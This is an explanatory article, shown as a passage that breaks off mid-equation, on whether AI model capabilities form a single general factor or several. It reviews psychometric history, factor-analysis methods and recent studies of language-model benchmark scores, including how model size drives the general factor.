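# Is machine generality one dimension or many?

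## What it would mean for generality to be one dimension

Researchers measure the abilities of AI models mainly with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which each model gets a score. One benchmark might contain school mathematics problems, another programming tasks, and another law exam questions. When researchers compare many models across many benchmarks, they find that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. A single statistical variable, called the general factor, accounts for most of the differences in their scores.

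Psychologists found the same regularity in people more than a century ago, and they still disagree about what it means. In AI, the disagreement matters for safety rules. If models really differ along one dimension, a rule can be tied to a single number for how capable a model is. If they differ along several, two models with the same number may be dangerous in quite different ways. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know what "general" means in this literature and how much a table of correlations can establish.

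### Two meanings of generality

In ordinary speech, a system is general if it can do many kinds of things. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, turn this into a definition. They weight each task *t* in a range of tasks by how likely it is to come up, and write f(t) for a model's performance on it, from 0 to 1. The model's generality is its expected performance, the weighted average of f(t) over the whole range. This definition doesn't refer to other models or assume that a hidden quantity called intelligence produces the scores. They treat that assumption as a separate claim, which they call realism and reject.

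Agents with the same average score can succeed and fail in very different patterns. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, describe two imaginary agents that both average 0.625. One solves nearly all the easy problems, but its success rate drops sharply as problems get harder. The other solves some problems and fails others at every level of difficulty, because it cannot do one of the four domains at all. To distinguish such cases, they plot an agent's success rate ψ(h) against difficulty *h*. Capability is the area under that curve, and generality is the reciprocal of the curve's spread, so an agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it scores as highly general. An assistant of modest capability that does a wide range of simple things can therefore be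 more general than a highly capable specialist. On a set of 25 letter-series problems, one human subject scored as more general but less capable than a computer program built for the task.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that in psychology, "general intelligence", or the general factor, describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. These correlations are measured across a population and show whether individuals who are better at one thing also tend to be better at another.

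A group of machines can be general in one sense and not the other. If fifty pocket calculators add, subtract and multiply, and differ only in how many digits they can handle, their scores on the three operations would correlate almost perfectly. That gives a very strong general factor, yet none of the calculators can write a sentence. If fifty assistants are all competent in law, medicine and programming and equally good on average, with each a little stronger in one field at the expense of the others, their scores would show no general factor, even though every one of them is general in the everyday sense.

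Factor studies measure only how much abilities go together across models, so they cannot include tasks on which every model gets the same score. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, its scores have no variance, its correlation with anything else is undefined, and the researcher has to leave it out. The same is true of a benchmark that every model solves. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that test makers deliberately remove items that everyone passes or everyone fails, because those items do not distinguish between test takers. So a finding that one factor explains 90% of the variance could hold even if there were a large class of tasks that no model can do, and it gives little guidance about which model will do them first.

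### Spearman, Thurstone and Carroll

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's standing in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell apart tones of nearly equal pitch. Every pair of measures correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for pitch discrimination and music. Psychologists now call this pattern, in which every pair of tests in a set has a positive correlation, the positive manifold. Spearman's explanation was a single general factor, *g*, on which all the tests draw to different degrees. In modern notation, person *i*'s standardised score on test *j* is

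zᵢⱼ = aⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the person's level of the general factor, and aⱼ is the test's loading, the strength with which it reflects that factor. The last term, eᵢⱼ, covers everything peculiar to the test, including luck on the day. If these leftover terms have nothing to do with one another, the correlation between any two tests is simply the product of their loadings:

rⱼₖ = aⱼaₖ

This is a demanding claim. It implies, for example, that r₁₃r₂₄ must equal r₁₄r₂₃ for any four tests, a condition Spearman used to check for a single factor. His early data roughly met this condition, but larger and more varied sets of tests did not. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) gives the history, doubts that anyone still seriously defends the theory in its original form. The positive manifold survived, but it is a much weaker finding. As the psychologist Eric Turkheimer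 pointed out in Cato Unbound (2007), an online magazine of debates, the tests in a set can all correlate positively and still need any number of dimensions to explain them.

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, had built a method on that possibility decades earlier. In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) determined the number of factors empirically for each set of tests, with Spearman's single factor as a special case. He accepted that it was legitimate to postulate a common factor of intelligence, since all mental tests correlate positively, but he objected that nobody could say which factor it was. A researcher can assemble several batteries of tests that each satisfy Spearman's condition, so that each has its own *g*. If the researcher then combines a few tests from each battery, the new set fails the condition. This leaves several candidates for the general factor, and choosing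 among them is, in Thurstone's words, "statistically arbitrary".

Later work settled on something of a compromise. John Carroll surveyed a large number of factor studies of human abilities and arranged the results as a hierarchy. Narrow abilities are at the bottom. Above them are broad ones such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (using what one has learnt), and *g* is at the top because the broad abilities correlate. Krakauer cites evidence that *g* factors from independently built human test batteries correlate above 0.95, so in people the choice of tests seems to matter less than Thurstone feared. Whether the same holds for AI benchmarks has to be tested separately.

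### From a table of scores to a number of factors

All the studies of AI models start from a score matrix, a table with one row for each of N models and one column for each of K benchmarks. The researcher standardises every column, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with scores between 20 and 30 counts as much as one with scores between 0 and 100. Call the result Z. The matrix of all pairwise correlations is then

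R = ZᵀZ / (N − 1)

with ones down the diagonal. Everything that follows works on R alone, so any two processes that produce the same R look identical to these methods.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the test scores that capture the most total variance. The weights of the first component form a vector v that solves Rv = λv, where R is the correlation matrix and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of that weighted sum. Each further component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Each standardised test has a variance of one, so the K eigenvalues add up to K, and the first component's share of the variance is λ₁/K. Studies that report the percentage of variance explained by one component usually mean this ratio. A component loading is most often defined as the correlation between a test and the component.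 Some papers, including Krakauer's, instead report the entries of v, which are smaller, so loadings from different papers are not always comparable.

Factor analysis looks similar and answers a different question. It splits each test's variance into a part it shares with other tests, which Thurstone called the communality, and a part unique to the test, made up of specific skill and measurement error. In matrix form,

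R = AAᵀ + U

where A holds the loadings and U is a diagonal matrix of unique variances. Only the shared part needs explaining. Principal component analysis makes no such split, and it packs error and quirks into the components along with everything else. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, regards this as a serious defect for anyone who wants to know about abilities. The worry there is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A benchmark score can be off because of wrong answer keys, or because a model met the questions during training, and a method with no term for error has to treat those distortions as if they were skill.

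Neither method determines by itself how many factors to keep. The simplest convention, the Kaiser rule, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above one, on the reasoning that a component with less variance than a single test summarises nothing. This is a lax standard for declaring a general factor. If three benchmarks all correlate at 0.05, the eigenvalues are 1.10, 0.95 and 0.95, so the rule keeps one component even though the benchmarks have almost nothing in common. Parallel analysis is stricter. The researcher shuffles each column of the score matrix separately to remove any real relation between benchmarks, computes the eigenvalues, repeats this many times, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues in the real data are larger than those in the shuffled data. Chance correlations are larger in small samples, so the same pattern of abilities may yield fewer factors from 20 models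 than from 500.

There is also the bifactor model, in which each test item reflects one general factor and one narrower factor independent of it. It is useful when tests fall into obvious groups. It also changes what "the variance explained by the general factor" means, and a small made-up case shows by how much. Suppose there are two coding benchmarks and two law benchmarks, with these correlations:

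| | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Law 1 | Law 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Coding 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Law 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Law 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Every correlation in the table is positive. The eigenvalues are 2.4, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first component explains 60% of the variance, and the Kaiser rule keeps two components. A bifactor model reproduces the table exactly. In it, a general factor explains 30% of the variance, a coding factor and a law factor together explain 50%, and the remaining 20% is unique to individual benchmarks. A model with no general factor, in which a coding ability and a law ability correlate at 0.375, also reproduces the table exactly. From the same table, one author could therefore correctly report a general factor that explains 60% of the variance, another a general factor that explains 30%, and a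 third two related abilities.

### Three benchmarks at 0.8

Now take a case that seems to strongly support one dimension. Three benchmarks, say in mathematics, coding and science questions, all correlate with each other at 0.8. When K tests share a common correlation r, the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + (K − 1)r and all the others are 1 − r. Here the eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first component weights the three benchmarks equally, so it is equivalent to the average score, and it accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance.

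Factor analysis gives a slightly lower figure. The loadings of each pair of benchmarks have to multiply to 0.8, so each loading is √0.8, about 0.89, and the factor accounts for 80% of the variance of each benchmark. The other 7 points in the component's 87% are variance specific to individual benchmarks, which the component includes because it averages their scores. The gap shrinks as the number of benchmarks grows, but with only a handful, the component overstates how much variance they share.

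Krakauer also summarizes the eigenvalues by their effective dimensionality, which is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when a single component accounts for all the variance and K when all K components are equal. It is about 1.3 for the three benchmarks and about 2.2 for the coding and law table.

Shalizi shows that positive correlations alone can account for some of the 87%. If all correlations in a table are positive, algebra guarantees a leading component on which every test loads positively, whatever produced the scores. In ten measurements of car models, for example, nearly everything except fuel economy loads positively on one factor, which amounts to the size of the car. When he drew random positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021),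 in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, estimate that *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance on real human tests, so the objection is strong there. It is weaker against a figure of 87%, which is far above what his random tables produced. A share that high does mean that one number summarises the scores well, but it doesn't explain why.

### The same matrix from many causes

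Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist and Spearman's most persistent critic, attacked the step from a good summary to a single cause. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, did it with dice. Let a boy's score on a test be the total of a number of dice, and let two tests have *l* dice in common, with *m* further dice in one and *k* in the other. The correlation between the two scores is

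r = l / √((l + m)(l + k))

Thomson designed ten imaginary tests whose scores depended on 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted toward one test each. The other 36 counted toward several tests, but never more than five, so by construction there was no general factor. Two of the tests, for example, used 20 and 21 dice and shared 5, which gave them a correlation of 0.244. He and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and he applied Spearman's own criterion to the scores. A true general factor should give a value of 1, and the dice gave 1.04. He calculated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand real subjects even to begin to tell his arrangement from one with a genuine general factor.

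He accepted that general ability might well exist, and said that as far as the mathematics went its existence was "an entirely open question". He also conceded to Spearman that he had chosen the arrangement of the dice deliberately. This is an obvious weakness, because there is little reason to expect the same arrangement in nature.

His later version removes the weakness. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, sets out the algebra. Suppose the mind holds N small independent abilities, which Thomson called bonds, and each test draws on them at random. One test uses a fraction p₁ of them and another a fraction p₂. On average they have p₁p₂N abilities in common, and the overlap formula gives an expected correlation of

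r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

For the three benchmarks, suppose there are 1,000 independent abilities and each benchmark draws at random on 800 of them. Any two benchmarks then share about 640 abilities, so their correlation is about 640/800, or 0.8. This gives the correlation matrix above, with the same eigenvalues and the same 87%. This matrix can therefore come from a single cause driving all three scores or from a thousand unrelated causes.

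Tredoux sides with Spearman and argues that the second world is really the first. If every bond can contribute to every test, the argument goes, each bond is already a small part of general ability, and Thomson has only divided *g* into pieces and relabelled the loadings. The algebra gives this considerable support. In Thomson's world, the total across all 1,000 abilities correlates with each benchmark at √0.8, which is exactly the loading that factor analysis found. Someone predicting a model's score on another broad benchmark can treat that total as a single ability without losing accuracy.

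The difference shows up with narrow tasks. If a task draws on only 1% of the abilities, the same formula gives it an expected correlation of √(0.01 × 0.8), or about 0.09, with each of the three benchmarks. Spearman's model can also accommodate such a task, by giving it a low loading. But in Thomson's model there is no general ability whose improvement raises performance on every task. An AI model with a high total may lack the ten abilities the task requires, and a weak one may happen to have them. A strong general factor among broad benchmarks is therefore poor evidence about such a task, which matters if the task is dangerous.

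Correlations cannot distinguish between the two worlds, but a geometric test might. Shalizi suggests one in his working notes, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010). If there are fewer factors than tests, the expected scores must lie on a flat surface of low dimension, whereas random sampling from many abilities seems to impose no such constraint. He leaves the idea for someone to work out and warns that he may have missed something. Without such a test, the evidence has to come from outside the table of scores, for example from observing what happens to other abilities when one changes.

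Two newer theories of human intelligence also do without a single cause, and both are more specific than Thomson was about what the many causes are. In process overlap theory, as Conway and colleagues describe it, a test item calls on several mental processes, and no process is necessary for all items. Processes of executive attention, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction, are used in very many tests, while verbal or spatial processes are used in fewer. Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but not for weak attention. The chance of a correct answer is therefore the product of the chances of passing the part of the item in each domain, so someone with a 0.9 chance on the spatial part and a 0.5 chance on the attentional part solves the item with probability 0.45. Test scores correlate because the tests share processes. Since some processes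 are used in many tests and others in only a few, the theory also yields Carroll's hierarchy, which Thomson's random draws do not. In this theory, *g* causes nothing and is a consequence of test performance, something like an index.

The mutualism model of Han van der Maas explains the positive manifold by growth. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, borrow equations from ecology, where species can help each other thrive. In the usual form, an ability xᵢ changes over time as

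dxᵢ/dt = cᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Lᵢ) + cᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Lᵢ

The first term on the right side is the ability's own growth at rate cᵢ towards a limit Lᵢ. The sum adds the help it gets from other abilities, with Mᵢⱼ as the strength of the help that ability *j* gives to ability *i*. Abilities that start out unrelated end up correlated, because a child who happens to be strong in one gains in the rest. Some direct evidence for this comes from *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019), which followed 227 children aged six to eight and replicated an earlier finding that vocabulary and reasoning each boost the other's growth. This supports mutualism for one pair of abilities in young children, but it doesn't show that mutualism explains the whole positive manifold.

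### Why AI models are an awkward population

All of this theory was developed to study people, and it assumes that the subjects are separate individuals from a natural population. That is roughly true of people, but it fails for AI models in several ways, most of which raise correlations.

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so two benchmarks may correlate because the same training data helps with both. Krakauer distinguishes this from a shared mechanism, such as the common network design of today's language models, and regards only the shared mechanism as close to a general ability in the causal sense. Many models also derive from the same base model. A public ranking can list dozens of fine-tuned versions of one base model, and these resemble each other, so a hundred rows in the score matrix may hold far fewer than a hundred independent observations.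 Standard significance tests treat the rows as independent, which makes their error margins too narrow.

Steady improvement also makes benchmarks correlate, because early models do badly on everything and later ones do well. Two benchmarks with no relation among models of the same year would still correlate at 0.8 across years if release date contributed four times as much variance as everything else combined. Model size has a similar effect, and Kearns argues that the general factor in models is largely a proxy for size. Developers also work to raise their scores on popular benchmarks, a feedback loop with no close parallel in human testing.

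A more basic problem is the choice of population. People form a definite population, but models, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe, have no natural one, and the researcher creates it by deciding which models to include. That decision alone can change the result. In the earlier example of three benchmarks correlated at 0.8, 80% of each benchmark's variance is shared and 20% is specific. If a researcher keeps only a band of models near the top, and the general factor's variance within that band is a quarter of what it was, the shared variance falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If the specific variance stays at 0.2, the correlation between any two benchmarks drops to 0.5. The first component then holds 67% of the variance instead of 87%, although no model has changed.

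## Three factors, one factor, eight factors: why studies count differently

The first factor analysis of large language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors, which it labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. It used published scores for 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023, taken from HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University. Later that year, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), which Ilić wrote with the psychologist Gilles Gignac, still found a general factor, but it accounted for only 66% of the variance, and the paper also found a narrower factor of knowledge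 and reading. In the same year, *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) found one factor in a set of Danish tests.

The models in these four studies are now several generations old, but newer data have not settled how many factors there are. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in 60 models, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor in 156 models.

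| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Rule for keeping factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 HELM tasks | Maximum likelihood factor analysis, factors free to correlate | Hull method | Three factors, together 82% of variance |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 subtests, 19 of them from MMLU | Principal axis factoring | Four rules, of which three favoured one factor | One factor, 85% |
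| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics | Bifactor model | Parallel analysis, then model fit | A general factor, 66%, and one narrower factor |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 Danish tests | Principal components and factor analysis | Parallel analysis | One factor, 75% or 95% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Principal axis factoring, factors kept uncorrelated | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | Eight factors |
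| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Principal axis factoring | Parallel analysis | One factor, 75% |

MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Maximum likelihood and principal axis factoring are two ways to estimate the same kind of factor model. The choice between them probably matters little here, but the differences in the other columns matter a great deal.

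### What the factors contain

Burnell and colleagues named their factors after the tasks that loaded on them. Summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage loaded on comprehension, while mathematics problems and abstract pattern puzzles loaded on reasoning. The language modelling factor mainly covered raw text prediction, scored by the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests, tended to have higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.44) but lower language modelling scores (−0.50), which is hard to explain with a single ability.

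Maimon and colleagues found eight finer factors, labelled general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialist question answering, social and ethical judgment, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. (In entailment tasks, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.) Tasks with the same format often fell under different factors. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of questions with short answers, but GPQA requires difficult scientific reasoning, while TriviaQA mostly requires the model to find a fact.

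Some of the eight factors are much weaker than others. Nine tasks load on general language understanding at 0.78 or more. The highest loading on social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so that factor explains only 14% of the variance even in the task that loads on it most strongly.

### The rule for keeping factors

Burnell and colleagues found three factors using the Hull method, which stops adding factors when more would improve the fit too little to justify the added complexity. Yet the average correlation between their 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the earlier eigenvalue formula the first principal component accounts for at least 58% of the variance. A researcher who only wanted to know how well one number summarises the models could have used the same scores to report a general factor about as strong as the one in human tests.

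Maimon and colleagues combined the Kaiser rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Both criteria tend to produce many factors. A 60-model by 44-task table of random numbers would have about 18 eigenvalues above one, so passing the Kaiser threshold is weak evidence of a real factor here. Parallel analysis would require the second eigenvalue to be nearly 3. The 85% requirement is also arbitrary. It would have kept only one factor in Ilić's data, where the first explained 85.4% of the variance, but it would have added a second factor to the one that Haznitrama and colleagues kept and a fourth to Burnell's three.

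Maimon and colleagues tested how stable their solution was. When they removed 30% of the models at random, the same eight factors reappeared with little change, and dropping any one task barely changed them. With only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the original eight stayed roughly the same and the additional ones looked redundant. This is good evidence that the eight-factor description doesn't depend on a few particular models or tasks, but weaker evidence for the number eight, because a stable description can still have more factors than the data require. They say that eight is not a uniquely correct resolution. The structure held up less well over time. When they fitted it to 48 older models and used it to reconstruct the scores of newer ones, the error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42.

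Parallel analysis errs in the other direction, keeping too few factors, when the first factor is very strong. It indicated one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, but a one-factor model fitted badly, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.81. (This index compares a model with one in which all tests are unrelated, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.) The likely reason is that the first factor left too little variance for a second to qualify. Twelve standardised tests have 12 units of variance, and with an average correlation of 0.73, the first component takes at least 9 of them. A second factor is kept only if its eigenvalue exceeds the second eigenvalue in random data of the same size, which is about 1.2. It would therefore need about 40% of the remaining variance, so the rule can miss real but smaller groupings of tests.

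Rules for counting factors may disagree even when applied to the same table. In Ilić's first study, three rules indicated one factor and parallel analysis indicated two. The second factor correlated at 0.80 with the first and was the main factor for only one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Ilić judged that the second factor would not replicate and dropped it. That was probably reasonable, but a researcher interested in truthfulness might have kept it.

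Holm and colleagues report that one principal component explains 75% of the variance in their Danish results, and that one factor explains 95%. No factor can capture more of the total variance than the first principal component, so the 95% is presumably a share of only the variance the tests have in common. The same models on the same tests can therefore look three-quarters or almost entirely one-dimensional, depending on which percentage is used.

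### Whether the factors may correlate

After estimating factors, researchers usually rotate them, which changes the loadings without changing how well the model fits. Burnell and colleagues used a rotation that lets factors correlate, and their factors correlated at 0.22 to 0.51. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, which keeps factors uncorrelated and pushes each one to load strongly on a small group of tasks. Ilić avoided rotations like varimax because they mathematically rule out a general factor.

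In the earlier example of two coding and two law benchmarks, tests of the same kind correlated at 0.8 and tests of different kinds at 0.3. With varimax, each coding test loads at 0.88 on a coding factor and 0.17 on a law factor, and the law tests do the reverse. These loadings still reproduce every correlation in the table, but the general factor, which accounted for 30% of the variance in the bifactor version, now shows up only in the 0.17 loadings, which most readers would ignore. The eight uncorrelated skills of Maimon and colleagues therefore cannot count as evidence against a general factor, because their method would have hidden one.

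### The choice of tests

The fall from 85% to 66% between Ilić's two studies comes partly from the tests and partly from the statistical model. Nineteen of the 22 subtests in the first study were MMLU exams, so they shared a format and scoring method. Ilić had also removed the subtests on which many models did no better than guessing. The remaining subtests correlated at 0.84 on average, which gives 85% under the eigenvalue formula.

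For the second study, Ilić and Gignac merged eleven MMLU subjects into three knowledge scores and gave mathematics more weight. The average correlation fell to 0.73, which implies that the first component explains about 75% of the variance. The bifactor model then assigned some of the shared variance to the narrower knowledge and reading factor, which left 66% for the general factor. So roughly half of the fall in variance explained came from the new data and half from the new model.

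Near-duplicate models seem to affect the results less than one might expect. The first study included every model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, and many were slight variations on one another. For the second, Ilić and Gignac filtered the models in three ways and got similar results each time. The strictest filter cut 3,862 models to 591.

An average correlation of 0.73 is far above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human tests, but measurement explains part of the gap. Some AI benchmarks have thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so their scores contain less random error. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. All twelve tests were also verbal or mathematical, and none covered spatial ability.

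Thurstone worried that each set of tests might have its own general factor. Ilić's first study provides limited evidence against this. He repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten subtests, and their general factors correlated at 0.99 on average. But both sets came almost entirely from MMLU, so this mostly shows that ten school and university subjects rank models much as ten others do. The Danish study allows a stricter comparison. One factor dominated the Danish tests too, but the models' overall scores in Danish correlated at only about 0.5 with their results on two English-language leaderboards. This is the pattern Thurstone worried about, although the two comparisons included only 12 and 15 models, so the figure is very uncertain.

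Haznitrama and colleagues chose tests that might fall outside the general factor. Their first ten benchmarks covered coding, science, mathematics, instruction following and the use of software tools. All loaded strongly on one factor, with loadings from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. Raven's matrices involve working out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. The spatial working memory test involves searching for tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. The Wisconsin card sorting test involves inferring a sorting rule from feedback and noticing when it changes.

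These tests appear to fit the same factor. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but the score on the matrices in image form correlated at only 0.09. Qwen3-VL-235B, a model with downloadable weights, solved 49% of these matrices and GPT-5 only 28%, while people average about 81% and guessing gives 12.5%. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the result is only a hint of a separate visual ability. Haznitrama and colleagues also did not include the three new tests in the factor analysis, for which ten models would have been far too few, so nobody yet knows whether the tests would add a second factor.

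One result does point to a distinct visual ability. Scores on the image matrices correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI 2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles on coloured grids. But the correlation is based on six models and depends largely on one, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% on ARC-AGI 2 while none of the other five reached 10%.

### The choice of models

When a study includes few models, a handful of unusual ones can create a factor. In the scores Burnell and colleagues published for each model, the two largest versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT score 3.6 and 3.1 on reasoning, and no other model scores above 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in reasoning scores. The smallest InstructGPT model scores −4.0 on language modelling and accounts for 56% of the variance in those scores.

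The reasoning factor therefore mostly describes the difference between two closely related models and the others available at the time. It may still be a real ability, since those two were the largest models in the set trained with both instruction tuning and human feedback. Burnell and colleagues knew that 29 models was a small sample and that their factor model fitted poorly, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples. They found nearly the same three factors. The factors are thus unlikely to be an artefact of the estimation method, but the second analysis used the same 29 models and so could not reduce the influence of the unusual ones.

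Among the 60 models that Maimon and colleagues studied, the open ones range only from 2 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Maimon and colleagues found a clear relation to size for just one of the eight skills, instruction following. If the general factor is largely a proxy for size, as Kearns argues from a reanalysis of leaderboard data, then a set of models with a narrow range of sizes should have a weaker general factor, and the effects of specialised training should be easier to see. That could partly explain why one study finds one factor and another finds eight. Nobody has tested this by analysing the same 44 tasks on a set with more very large models.

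### Intelligence or achievement

However many factors researchers find, they still have to interpret them. Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether their factor indicates artificial general intelligence or achievement. Psychologists use "intelligence" for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems and "achievement" for what someone has learnt. A student who has practised on hundreds of old exam papers may do well in every subject without being quick to learn anything new. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, so a model could likewise do well on many benchmarks because it has seen more material like them.

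Correlations can't settle this, because either better learning or better reasoning would raise many scores together. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had already argued that intelligence tests require novelty and that the evidence on language models may fit achievement better than intelligence. Gignac and Ilić also recall a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued in 2011, after IBM's Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write new tests, and the machine would have to take them without any data or programs supplied for the purpose.

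Ilić and Gignac think that language models partly meet this standard, since developers are not supposed to train on the benchmarks. But experts on human intelligence didn't write those benchmarks, and the models still failed to apply some of what they had learnt to new cases. Ilić and Gignac settled on the neutral name "artificial general ability". Whether the factor reflects achievement matters when someone uses it to predict performance on a new kind of task. If it does, the prediction should hold where the task resembles the training data and weaken as the resemblance decreases.

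### One hierarchy, with an exception

Carroll's hierarchy could reconcile the counts if studies that report one factor describe its top level and studies that report several describe a lower one. Burnell's three factors fit this reading. Comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlate at 0.22. Under Spearman's rule, each correlation is the product of two loadings, so a general factor above these three would have loadings of about 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling. Three correlations are too few to test such a model, and the lowest has a margin from −0.14 to 0.53. The three-factor result is still consistent with a general factor, which in these data would be almost identical to comprehension.

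Ilić and Gignac tested for a hierarchy of abilities in language models. Based on research on people, they expected four broad abilities under the general one: fluid reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The statistical model failed because it gave negative variances, which are impossible. Specialist knowledge merged with reading and writing into one factor, and neither fluid reasoning nor quantitative knowledge separated from the general factor. Language models may well have a hierarchy, but on this evidence it isn't the human one. The single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found could be the top of the same structure. A lower level is hard to detect without several similar tests, and their ten benchmarks include few of any one kind.

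The study by Maimon and colleagues fits less easily. They compared their results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. For the 13 models with Arena ratings, the ratings correlated at 0.97 with scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, and at −0.81 with scores on the entailment and bias skill. Given these correlations, the two sets of scores must correlate with each other at about −0.64 or lower. Models that did well on one mostly did badly on the other, which shouldn't happen if every ability rises with a general factor.

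This could be a real exception to the positive manifold, at least among those 13 models. Maimon and colleagues suggest that skill at entailment goes with cautious, rigid answers that people dislike, but this doesn't explain why the same models did badly on HotpotQA. A measurement problem seems at least as likely. Maimon and colleagues accepted models that gave a valid answer on as few as half of the examples, so some scores may partly reflect whether a model followed the answer format. Some of the rankings are also odd. For example, Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open chat model, is in the top two for graduate-level reasoning, alongside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They have released their table of scores, so anyone can check by rerunning the analysis with correlated factors and parallel analysis.

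## The open leaderboard: how much of the general factor is model size

Larger AI models tend to do better at almost everything. Testing small and large models together should therefore produce a general factor even if the abilities have nothing else in common. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard is useful for checking how much of the factor comes from size, because it ran the same tests on open models and listed each model's number of parameters. When it closed in March 2025, its second version covered 4,576 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. All of them are well behind today's best models, so the results may not apply to those.

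### Size as a source of predictions

At first, researchers treated the link with size as an advantage. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto wanted to forecast how models would do on hard tasks without training any new ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), they collected benchmark scores for 77 base models (models not further trained to follow instructions) from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trained in much the same way at several sizes. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

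They then linked these components to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

S = θ log C + ν

Here S is a model's position on the components, C is its training compute, and θ and ν vary by family. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with log C (R² above 0.9). A second equation, the same for all families, predicted a model's score on a harder task from S. Fitted only to data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, it accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions towards a goal.

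This is close to a one-dimensional picture. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but the same few dimensions describe them all. However, Ruan and colleagues found that agent performance depended most on programming ability, which a model's position on the 80% component alone would have left out.

### Taking size out of the scores

Kearns treats the same link as a flaw. The data are the scores of 4,395 leaderboard models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of items as people swap them. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. To remove the effect of size, Kearns fitted a curve to each subtask:

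expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

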